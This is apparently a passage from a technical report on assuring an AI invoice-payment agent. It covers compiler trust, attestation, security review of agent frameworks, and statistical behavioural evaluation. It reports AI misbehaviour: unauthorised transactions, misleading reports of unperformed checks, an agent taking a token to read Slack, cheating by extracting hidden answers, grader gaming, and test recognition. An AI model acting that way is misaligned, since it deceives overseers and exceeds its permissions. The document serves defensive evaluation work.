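All these checks rely on the compiler being trustworthy. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code cannot establish that. An attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler. The first adds a secret password to the system's login program when the compiler compiles it. The second inserts both pieces again when the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both pieces from the source, but the executable compiler still puts them back into every new version of itself that it compiles.

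A compiler like this could leave the £10,000 check out of the invoice kernel, and the proof about the source would still be correct. A reproducible build would not reveal the missing check, because two people who use the same compiler would get the same file without it.

David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling* uses a second compiler to test for the attack. Let *s* be the suspect compiler's source and *A* its executable, and suppose *A* produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles *s*. Let *T* be an unrelated compiler for the same language.

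1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, is a different file from *A*, because *T* generates different machine code, but it should behave as *s* describes.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁. Call the result *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, byte for byte.

If *A* matches its source, then *A* and *A*₁ are two translations of the same source. They produce the same output from the same input, so *A*₂ is identical to *A*. If the files differ, either *A* does not match its source or something else, such as a date, got into the build. A match is strong evidence that *A* is clean, since *T* would otherwise have to contain the same trick, aimed at an unrelated compiler.

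The test only compares the compiler with its source, so it would miss an ordinary bug in that source. For the invoice kernel, such a bug is more likely than deliberate sabotage. A formally verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, reduces that risk. If the kernel isn't built with one, the compiler's correctness stays on the list of assumptions.

### Testing production code against the proved model

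Sometimes the proof is about a model of the program rather than the production code. Cedar's proofs cover a 1,673-line model in Lean, while the program that Disselkoen and colleagues shipped has 15,693 lines of Rust. They considered shipping code compiled from Lean but decided against it, partly because few programmers know the language and partly because a bug in its compiler could open a security hole.

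The evidence that the Rust program matches the model comes from *conformance testing*, which compares their answers on random inputs. A hash cannot show this match because the program and the model are different texts. Each input consists of generated rules, data and a request, and any difference between the two answers means that one of the programs has a bug.

The bug can be in the proved model. Cedar's engineers found ten bugs by this comparison, and one was in the model, which rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. In another case, the Rust program accepted addresses written in octal, where 010 means 8, and the model did not. The two programs also measured the length of a text differently. The engineers concluded that users would find this confusing too, and dropped the feature.

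The hard part is generating test inputs that reach the interesting code. In one of Cedar's generators, 35.5% of the conditions were the literal "true" or "false", so they tested almost nothing. The engineers added another generator, in which 9.7% were. Tests still missed at least nine bugs. Three appeared only with inputs that the generators failed to produce, three appeared only with malformed input, which the generators did not systematically make, and three were in functions that no test called. The work on the proofs caught one of the nine.

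In 2024, Cedar's developers ran each test for six hours a day. They now run about 100 million comparisons a night, and they release a new version only if the model, the proofs and these tests are up to date. AWS customers write their rules for agents' tool calls in Cedar, so this evidence concerns a control that companies already use.

Source assurance covers the program that applies the rules, but the rules need their own review, especially if a language model wrote them. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that has a model draft Cedar rules and uses Cedar's checking tools to correct them. On 200 test cases, its rules were equivalent to the reference rules 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote them directly. In the other 22 cases, even a correct Cedar program would have applied the wrong rules.

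The invoice kernel also needs conformance tests if its proof covers a model. Because the kernel keeps a running total, the tests must compare the code with the model over whole sequences of requests. If the tester generates payees at random, the kernel will refuse nearly all the requests and the tests will never reach the daily limit. Some bugs are hard to find even with listed payees. Suppose the production code requires *S* + *a* < 100,000 where the model has *S* + *a* ≤ 100,000. The two differ only when a payment brings the total to exactly £100,000.00. Once the total is within £10,000 of the limit, a random amount in whole pence up to £10,000 has a one in a million chance of hitting it exactly. A million such requests would expose the bug with a probability of about 63%. A generator that sometimes requests exactly the remaining amount will expose it almost at once.

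Running only some of the tests is also risky. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) reports that a daily full comparison found nine divergences that a sampled check had missed.

### Weights, prompts and documents

Much of what determines an agent's behaviour is not code in the usual sense. The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers it learned in training. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can hash the weights file and check the developer's signature to show that today's model is the one it tested last month. These checks don't show how the model was trained, and the hash would still match if somebody had trained the model to misbehave on a secret phrase.

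The prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, is a short text that the company can review and hash like source code. Tool descriptions, which tell the model what each tool does, need more care because they often come from an outside server whose owner can rewrite them at any time. The company should store the hash of each description it approves and stop the agent if the text changes. *Skills* are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They belong in the lock file with the other dependencies. If a skill tells the agent to fetch its latest instructions from a website, the lock file doesn't fix what the agent will read, so a reviewer has to look for such lines.

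Nobody can approve an invoice's hash in advance, because every invoice is new. The company can record the hash when the invoice arrives, so investigators can later establish exactly what the model read. If suppliers sign their invoices, the company can also check who sent them. The forged £4,000 invoice would fail that check unless the forger had the supplier's signing key.

With a hosted model, the company sends text to a provider and gets text back. It can establish that it reached the provider's servers, keep every request and answer, and usually request a particular model version by name. It cannot see which weights produced an answer, whether the provider put its own instructions before the prompt, or whether the provider switched to a compressed copy of the model to save money. Sending the same fifty invoices every morning and comparing the answers will reveal large changes, but normal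 variation between a model's answers can mask small ones.

If the provider does switch models, the kernel's limits still hold, but the company's behavioural tests may no longer apply.

### Remote attestation

A server's check of its own files can give the wrong result if an intruder controls the operating system. If a company runs the agent for its customers, they also have to trust what the company tells them about the software on the server. *Remote attestation* addresses both problems with a statement of which program is running, signed by hardware and involving no assessment by an outside body.

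*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents whose developers advertise a *guardrail*, a program that checks what the agent does or writes. The developer wants to keep the agent secret, and the customer wants to know that the guardrail ran. The method relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the machine owner's other programs.

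1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program *f*, which handles everything that goes into and comes out of the agent.
2. The trusted environment loads *f* and computes a hash of it, *m*.
3. Only then does *f* load the developer's private agent, which therefore isn't part of *m*.
4. A customer sends a request *x*. The agent answers under the guardrail's supervision with a response *r*, and *f* computes *d*, a hash of *x* and *r* together.
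5. The platform signs a document that contains *m* and *d*. The signing key never leaves the platform, so the developer can't forge the document.
6. The customer checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash expected for the public source of *f*, and compares *d* with a hash of the request and response.

The last step requires a reproducible build, because the customer must be able to get the same *m* from the source. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the signed document, or the response, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the trusted environment made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, while an ordinary one would have cost about $0.01.

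Jin and colleagues warn against treating such a document as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and a valid signature doesn't improve that rate. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test against it repeatedly until something gets through. If *f* has a weakness that lets the agent run commands inside the trusted environment, the agent may bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that cannot run as a program.

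The customer also has to trust the cloud provider, here AWS, to compute *m* correctly. The agent in the experiment called GPT-5.1, an outside company's model. The customer can verify from the public code which service *f* calls, but not which weights that service uses.

The invoice kernel could take the guardrail's place in this scheme. A key service could then release the bank credential only to a program with the approved *m*, so an altered kernel could not pay anyone. The attestation would still not cover the approved list or the value of *S* that the kernel reads back after a restart, because *m* is a hash of the program and these are data.

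### The invoice agent's bill of materials

A *software bill of materials* lists the parts of a program, as a food label lists ingredients. SLSA compares its own levels to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make such a label believable. An agent's bill of materials must also list the parts that aren't code.

| Part | What the company records | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
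| Specification and proof | Hash of the version that the proof checkers accepted, and the checkers' versions | Whether the three rules are the right ones |
| Kernel source | Hash of the approved version, signatures of author and reviewer, and conformance results if the proof covers a separate model | Mistakes that both people and the tests missed |
| Kernel executable | Hash, signed provenance, and the result of an independent rebuild | Errors that the compiler introduced |
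| Compiler | Version, hash, and the result of double-compiling | Ordinary bugs in the compiler's source |
| Libraries and other packages | Lock file, and provenance that names each project's real repository | Bad code from the projects themselves |
| Limits and approved list | Hash of each version, who changed it, and when | Whether each account number belongs to the supplier |
| Hosted model | Provider, version name, and answers to the daily test invoices | Which weights the provider uses |
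| Prompt, tool descriptions and skills | Hashes of the approved texts | How the model responds to them |
| Invoices | Hash and sender of each, on arrival | Whether the company owes the money |

On 21 October, a company with a list like this could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and known within minutes whether to change its passwords. But the list contains only what somebody knowingly installed. It doesn't include the bank password that a developer left on the server, so the company needs a security review to find that.

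## Security review of everything the proof does not cover

A security review of an agent system should start by checking for complete mediation, because a single route around the kernel, such as the leftover bank password, lets the agent ignore all three payment limits.

The review also has to cover the programming language's runtime, the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware, because Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover faults in them. A *sandbox* restricts which files, programs and network addresses a program can use. Engineers usually audit sandboxes instead of proving them correct, and audits miss flaws. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that gives a program privileges it should not have. The flaw existed for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it.

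### The search for routes around the kernel

1. Draw the system. Show every program, machine, account and person, and mark each point where data or commands pass from something the company trusts less to something it trusts more.
2. List every way the agent can affect the world.
3. For each one, check whether it passes through the kernel.
4. Review the code, configuration, credentials and hosting that each answer depends on.

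Security engineers call the early part of this work *threat modelling*. The list in step 2 should include the agent's official tools, the network addresses the agent can reach, the files it can read or write, and the people who act on its messages. The usual mistake is to list only the official tools.

The company should then ask the bank which logins, keys and connected applications can order payments from the account. If the bank lists four and the drawing shows one, the drawing is missing three routes. No reviewer can prove that a list of routes is complete, but the bank's records don't depend on what the company remembers about its own server.

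| Route to the company's money | Does the kernel check it? | Repair | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's payment tool | Yes | None | Send requests that break each rule, and confirm that the bank receives nothing |
| A bank password left on the agent's server | No | Revoke it, and keep bank credentials only on the kernel's machine | Try the old password, and search disks, logs and backups for others |
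| The accounting tool's own payment function | No | Give the agent a read-only account in the accounting software | Order a payment from that account |
| An administrator who edits the approved list | Yes, but against the edited list | Require a second person to approve each change | Try to make a change alone |
| An email from the agent asking a clerk to pay | No | Have clerks treat it like any other unverified request | Send one and see what happens |

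The company connected the accounting software so that the agent could look up purchase orders, but the software also has a function that pays bills through its own link to the bank. To keep the agent from paying bills, the company has to remove the agent's permission to use that function in the accounting software itself. Hiding the function from the model is not enough, because a script could still call it directly from the agent's account.

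Complete mediation still holds when an administrator changes the list or the limits, because the kernel still checks every payment. The reviewer should ask who can make these changes, and whether the agent could get one made by using a saved login or by filing a request that a busy administrator approves without reading. A second approver helps only if they check something new, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

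Hosting can also break a limit. Suppose the company runs two copies of the kernel so that payments continue when one machine fails. If each copy keeps its own *S*, they can release £200,000 a day between them, even though the theorem holds for each copy.

A reviewer should assume that the agent will find any such gap. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that three US agencies published practices on 16 October 2026 telling organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The advice also suits the invoice agent, especially after a year in which several agents reached outside systems.

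They recommend sending all network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed addresses. If the agent's server can reach only the model provider, the kernel and the accounting software, a script with a leftover password cannot connect directly to the bank. The accounting software could still connect to the bank, so the agent's account in that software needs its own restriction.

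### What each kind of review finds

| Method | What the reviewer does | What it finds well | What it tends to miss | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Goes through the drawing and the rules with the builders | Routes around the kernel, and missing rules | Coding mistakes, and anything absent from the drawing | A security engineer from another team, with someone who knows how the company pays its bills |
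| Manual code review | Reads the code | Faulty logic, such as a missing check for negative amounts | The settings of the live system | A programmer who did not write the code |
| Static analysis | Uses a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it | Common mistakes across large amounts of code | Unusual errors of logic, and live settings | The developers, at every change |
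| Fuzzing | Feeds the program huge numbers of altered inputs | Crashes and memory errors in code that reads files or messages | Wrong answers that cause no crash | The developers, continuously |
| Penetration test | Attacks the running system, with permission | Bad settings, leftover credentials, and small weaknesses that combine | Whatever the testers had no time to try | Outside specialists |

Penetration testers often start from the internet. For an agent system, they should also start with the agent's own account, tools and files, because the kernel is meant to contain something already inside the system.

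Fuzzing can miss a plain error even after many runs. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote the part of Linux that reads a video device's description of itself in Rust, a safer language. The engineers gave the old and new versions the same inputs and, after repairing one mismatch, saw no difference in 54,019 runs. Yet both versions calculated the same wrong size for a block of memory, because a multiplication could overflow. Comparing the versions could not expose an error they shared. The engineers found it by examining the value itself.

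The invoice kernel's conformance tests also miss flaws that the production code shares with the proved model. If both accept a payment of −£10,000, the tests will find no disagreement.

### A published example: the review of zlib

zlib is a data-compression library that many Linux systems include. Six auditors spent 32 working days on it in December 2025 and January 2026, with access to the source code. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2026) names the version they examined, 1.3.1.2, and puts the folder of contributed code out of scope, although many developers build on that code. Each finding has an identifier, a severity, the affected file and a recommended repair, and most come with a small program that demonstrates the fault.

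| Severity | Number | Weaknesses and consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | Long text can overrun its block of memory and crash the program, or possibly let an attacker take it over, in builds that use an old option |
| Medium | 2 | A negative length makes a function run for ever; threads that start together can corrupt a shared table, in builds that use another option |
| Low | 2 | Two copying functions carry over leftover contents of memory |
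| Low, as advice on hardening | 5 | Examples are missing protective compiler settings and sums that can overflow |

The two Medium findings correspond to the negative payment and the two £4,000 requests that arrive together in the invoice kernel. A related function in zlib already rejected negative lengths, and the project had dismissed an earlier report of the symptom as the caller's mistake. The project had also documented all its code as safe to use with several threads.

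The High-severity finding appears to be a flaw that someone reported in 2003 and that was never fully removed. If so, it survived in one of the most closely studied C libraries, which makes a long history of scrutiny weaker evidence of security than it sounds. The flaw affects only certain builds, so a company needs to know which build options produced its copy to tell whether the finding matters.

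7ASecurity confirmed that the fixes for the High finding and both Medium findings worked. Two of the hardening items have no retest note, so they cannot be assumed fixed. The auditors also rated zlib's release process at SLSA Build Level 0 "at best" because the maintainer builds releases on a local computer. Although zlib is small and mature, 32 days were not enough to examine it fully, and the auditors recommended a larger budget next time for more fuzzing and for platform-specific behaviour.

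### What reviews of agent software have found

Agent software is much younger. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that controls a user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps, became very popular in January 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified the 470 security advisories filed against it between 31 January and 15 April.

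| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Nearest counterpart in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the parts and checks logins | 121 | The connection between the model and the kernel |
| Message channels | 119 | The mailbox where invoices arrive |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | The kernel |
| Tool calls | 69 | The payment and accounting tools |
| Sandbox | 39 | The sandbox on the agent's server |
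| Plug-ins and skills | 28 | The agent's skills |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | Invoices and the prompt |
| Everything else | 6 | |

The count of 470 advisories depends partly on how many people were looking, so it cannot be used to rank OpenClaw against a product that nobody has examined. The distribution is more useful to a reviewer. About a quarter of the advisories concern the command rules and the sandbox, the two parts meant to contain the agent. Only 11 concern the text the model reads, which gets most of the public attention.

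Thirteen advisories describe cases where OpenClaw checked a sender against its approved list using a name the sender could change. On one messaging service, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" received Alice's permissions. The developers' test for this passed because it checked that matching by name worked. The invoice kernel would have the same weakness if *L* held suppliers' names instead of account numbers.

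The command rules checked the text of a command, and they did not catch many of the ways to write a forbidden one. OpenClaw never enforced the sandbox's isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on how each user had configured other software.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of these faults to OpenClaw checking permissions separately in each part. Fifteen message channels each had their own version of the check, whereas Anderson's panel had asked for a single mechanism small enough to analyse. Scattered checks also make severity ratings misleading. The flaws in three advisories, each rated only Moderate or High, together let an attacker without a login run programs on the user's machine.

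Many agents use outside functions through *tool servers*, which follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Estimates of how many of these servers are vulnerable depend heavily on the method. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, analysed 67,057 servers from six registries and identified 833 as vulnerable. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and flagged 11.14% for a serious weakness. After measuring the scanner's accuracy on 414 hand-labelled findings, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, so roughly a third of the flagged servers were false alarms. A company that buys an automated scan should ask for its results to be corrected in the same way.

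Source code does not show how a live server is configured, so Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 running servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of those servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, the standard method for controlling access. Across a wider group of 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. Padilla works independently and used a self-built testing tool. All the servers were open to the internet, so the figures are weak evidence about tools inside a company's network.

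Reviews of tool servers also go out of date quickly. Kraishan found that 40.6% of servers with more than one version had silently changed what they offered. Another 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registered name, and the protocol does not notify installed clients when this happens. The invoice company should record the address of its accounting tool along with the hash of its description, and repeat the review when either changes.

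### How AI changes the value of a clean review

A security review with no findings shows that particular people, using particular tools, found nothing in a given number of days. It becomes weaker evidence of security when searching for flaws takes less effort, even if the code hasn't changed.

Searching for vulnerabilities is getting easier. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports that an AI system had found 39 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows by May 2026, 31 in system services and 8 in drivers. Microsoft's security team received all of them, 23 have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the rewards came to $203,000. The system worked from compiled programs without their source code, so keeping source code secret now gives a supplier less protection. General-purpose agents found flaws almost as well as the specialised system, but had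 trouble confirming them with a working demonstration unless the researchers gave them better tools.

Other people may well find the same flaw at about the same time. Klaus's team, which used language models at every step, reported the video fault ten days after somebody else had. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to leave a known flaw unrepaired on the assumption that nobody else knows about it.

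Defenders have these tools too. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) identified 469 published advisories whose fixes publicly credit an AI agent, compared with 13,199 others over the same 19 months. Just over half of the 469 concerned high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

A company can pay for two security reviews and use their overlap to estimate roughly how many flaws both missed. If the first team finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. For example, if the teams find 10 and 8 flaws, with 4 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones, which raises *m* and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is especially unreliable when the same AI model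 does both reviews.

The proof of the three payment limits already covers every request, so better search doesn't weaken it. The company should therefore spend most of its review budget on the code around the kernel and run AI-assisted searches there at every release.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI", which affects searches for their documents. NIST's work on agents grew out of its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the result, published on 27 October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity and minimal, temporary, revocable access. Its permissions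 should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

The leftover bank password breaks the rule on access, an old kind of mistake. In an August post, NIST described many of agents' identity problems as decades old.

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, and is developing selections from it for AI. Its plan includes single agents and groups of agents, but the first outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers systems that make predictions.

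*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 sets of guidance on their coverage of 193 threats to agents. The highest score, 65.3%, went to the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. NIST's general framework for AI risk scored 48.7%. Even OWASP's guidance offered a direct and specific remedy for only 14.5% of the threats. A company should diagram its own system first and then check it against these documents for omissions, because no general list will include the company's particular tools, such as its accounting tool.

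### Reporting a review so that it counts as evidence

A summary such as "An outside firm tested the system and found no critical issues" is close to useless because it omits what the firm tested and how hard it tried. A useful summary for the invoice agent, with invented details, might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Kernel, settings and prompt with the hashes in the bill of materials; accounting software as installed on 2 November |
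| Scope | Agent's server, both copies of the kernel, bank connection, accounting tool, and changes to the approved list. Excluded: the bank's own systems and the model provider |
| Effort | Three reviewers, 15 working days |
| Methods | Design review; manual review of the code around the kernel; fuzzing of the code that reads requests; penetration test starting from the agent's account |
| Findings | High: leftover bank password, payment function in the accounting tool. Medium: separate daily totals in the two kernels, one-person changes to the approved list |
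| Unresolved | One-person changes to the list, until new software arrives in January. The finance director has accepted the risk and checks every change weekly |
| Retest | On 20 November the reviewers tried the old password and the payment function, and both failed. Requests sent to both kernels together stayed within one limit of £100,000 |

Reviewers should state which of the proof's assumptions each unresolved finding affects. Here, the affected assumptions are that only authorised staff can change the list and that the account numbers are right. A weekly check could leave a fraudulent account on the list for up to seven days, during which the kernel could release as much as £700,000 to it.

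## Behavioural evaluation: how the agent acts within what the kernel allows

Even if the security review closes every route around the kernel, the kernel will still release £4,000 to a listed supplier for a forged invoice if the agent orders the payment. A *behavioural evaluation* estimates how often the agent orders such payments. The company runs the agent on a set of invoices, counts the wrong payments and calculates which failure rates are consistent with that count. Moon and Varshney would call the result a distributional guarantee, since it covers only invoices like those in the test.

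### Designing the test

Turning the owner's target of fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 into a test takes six steps:

1. Define a failure that anyone can recognise from the records.
2. Sample tasks from the intended use.
3. Fix the version and the settings.
4. Run the whole system, not the bare model.
5. Score what happened, not what the agent reported.
6. Publish the failures along with the rate.

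The company already has a definition of a wrong payment. Because the rate of wrong payments is a share of the payments made, an agent could score perfectly by paying very few invoices. The company therefore also has to count the invoices it owed that the agent left unpaid.

The company can draw a random sample of invoices from the past few months, including those its clerks rejected. Somebody has to work out the right answer for each one from orders and delivery notes, because copying what the company paid would treat the clerks' mistakes as correct.

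A random sample contains few rare cases, so the company should write a second set around its rules. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate such cases from a structured description of an industry's regulations. Each rule produces at least one case where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should detect a violation. A rule with a numerical threshold also produces cases just above and below the threshold. The method covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on their list, though cases built around imagined users covered less, at 33.1%. The company should report results from this second set separately, because it contains far more hard cases than a normal day's work.

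Settings such as a model's default instructions can change its failure rate several-fold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ambiguous office tasks with many chances to go wrong. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval, and 7.4% with them. The same instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%.

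A test of the model alone can also miss faults in the software around it. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that checked new customers against a UN sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a rule for converting names dropped the Vietnamese accents.

The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, such as claims of actions or checks that never happened. Sol produced these four times as often as Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the next version more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. The invoice company should therefore connect the agent to a simulated bank and compare the orders the bank receives with the correct ones.

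Publishing the failures matters because a rate doesn't show what went wrong. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour. In one run, the user had asked why some notifications arrived twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. A reader who knows this can ask whether the invoice agent's server holds any similar tokens.

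### How many payments the test needs

Let *p* be the true share of wrong payments. Assume for now that the tests are independent, so a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. The chance that all *n* payments are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. After a test with no failures, the bound therefore solves

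(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For a bound of 0.1%, the company needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 payments, or about fifteen days of normal business. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so a quick estimate of the bound is 3/*n*.

Now suppose the agent gets 3 payments wrong out of 3,000. The observed rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could easily be higher. The bound is now the value of *p* at which 3 or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With many tests and a small *p*, the number of failures closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *np*. Adding its probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 failures gives

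e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.05.

The solution is λ ≈ 7.75, so the bound is 7.75/3,000, or about 0.26%. To get the bound down to 0.1% with 3 failures, the company would need about 7,750 payments.

A zero-failure test is hard to pass, even for an agent that meets the target. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would complete 2,995 payments without a failure only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good agent, but the company has to choose the number of payments and the number of failures allowed in advance. A test planned from the start to allow one failure would need 4,742 payments. If the company instead plans for 2,995 and extends the test to 4,742 whenever it sees one failure, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing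 at one stage or the other, instead of 5%.

Testing many versions has a similar effect. If the company tries five versions, each with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one will pass about 23% of the time. The company should report all five results, or test the chosen version again on fresh invoices.

### Tests that resemble one another

Finding the right answer for thousands of real invoices is slow, so the company may generate test invoices instead. It writes 100 templates, such as an invoice that charges twice for delivery, and makes 30 variants of each with different names, dates and amounts. This gives 3,000 tests, but they aren't independent. An agent that overlooks the double charge in one variant will probably overlook it in some of the others.

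The correlation ρ between failures on two variants of a template measures this. If the agent fails on one variant, its chance of failing on another is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With ρ = 0.2 and a small *p*, this chance is about 20%.

To find out how many independent tests the 3,000 are worth, score each wrong payment as 1 and each right one as 0. Every score has variance σ² = *p*(1 − *p*). With *k* templates of *m* variants, there are *n* = *km* tests, and if they were independent the variance of the total would be *n*σ². The correlation adds ρσ² for every ordered pair of different variants from the same template. There are *n*(*m* − 1) such pairs, so the variance of the total is

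*n*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the measured failure rate. For *n*′ independent tests, that variance would be σ²/*n*′. Setting the two equal gives

*n*′ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Here the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, and *n*′ is about 441. With no failures, the bound is roughly 3/441, or 0.7%, seven times the owner's limit of 0.1%. This is a rule of thumb, because the exact bound depends on how the failures cluster. Some patterns with the same correlation give a lower figure, though still well above the limit.

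Making more variants of each template hardly helps. As *m* grows, *n*′ approaches *k*/ρ, so 100 templates with a correlation of 0.2 can never be worth more than 500 independent tests. At the same correlation, 3,000 tests made from 1,000 templates with 3 variants each would be worth about 2,143 independent tests.

A test with no failures provides no data on the correlation, so the company has to estimate it from something that did fail, such as an earlier version of the agent. A supplier who reports only "3,000 tests, no failures" has left out the correlation, which is the most important number.

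### Broken graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and had three experts review each problem. Many developers used it to show how well their models could program.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were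 not in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems the model had trouble with, and broken problems are likely to be over-represented among those. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of all 500.

Memorised answers can also raise scores on the benchmark. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems, which means it had seen them in training. Since broken tests lower scores, the overall result could be too low or too high. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

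Grading errors matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose 3 of 3,000 payments are wrong, and the program that grades them is right 99% of the time. It will flag about 30 correct payments along with the wrong ones, so the measured failure rate will be around eleven times the true rate. A clerk can easily correct this by rechecking every payment the program flags.

Failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If the grader catches 90% of wrong payments, a test with no flagged payments bounds 0.9*p* instead of *p*, so the company needs 3,328 payments instead of 2,995. The company can measure the grader's catch rate by planting known wrong payments in the records.

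### Deciding what counts as success

Even an accurate grader needs a rule for unusual cases. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

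| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more.

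The same thing could happen to the invoice company. Suppose the agent finds the file of right answers during the test and uses it for 12 of 3,000 payments, getting all 12 right. The upper bound is 0.1% if the company counts those 12 as successes and about 0.65% if it counts them as failures. Discarding them also gives 0.1%, but the agent may have opened the file because those invoices were difficult. The company should count them as failures, move the file and run the test again.

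How often an agent games the grader depends on the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, summarising a TechCrunch report on tests by the company Gray Swan, gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that somebody is testing it. OpenAI's card reports how often this recognition appeared in Astra's written reasoning in the replayed Codex tasks and in deception tests run by an outside group, Apollo Research. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for its Claude models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in real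 use.

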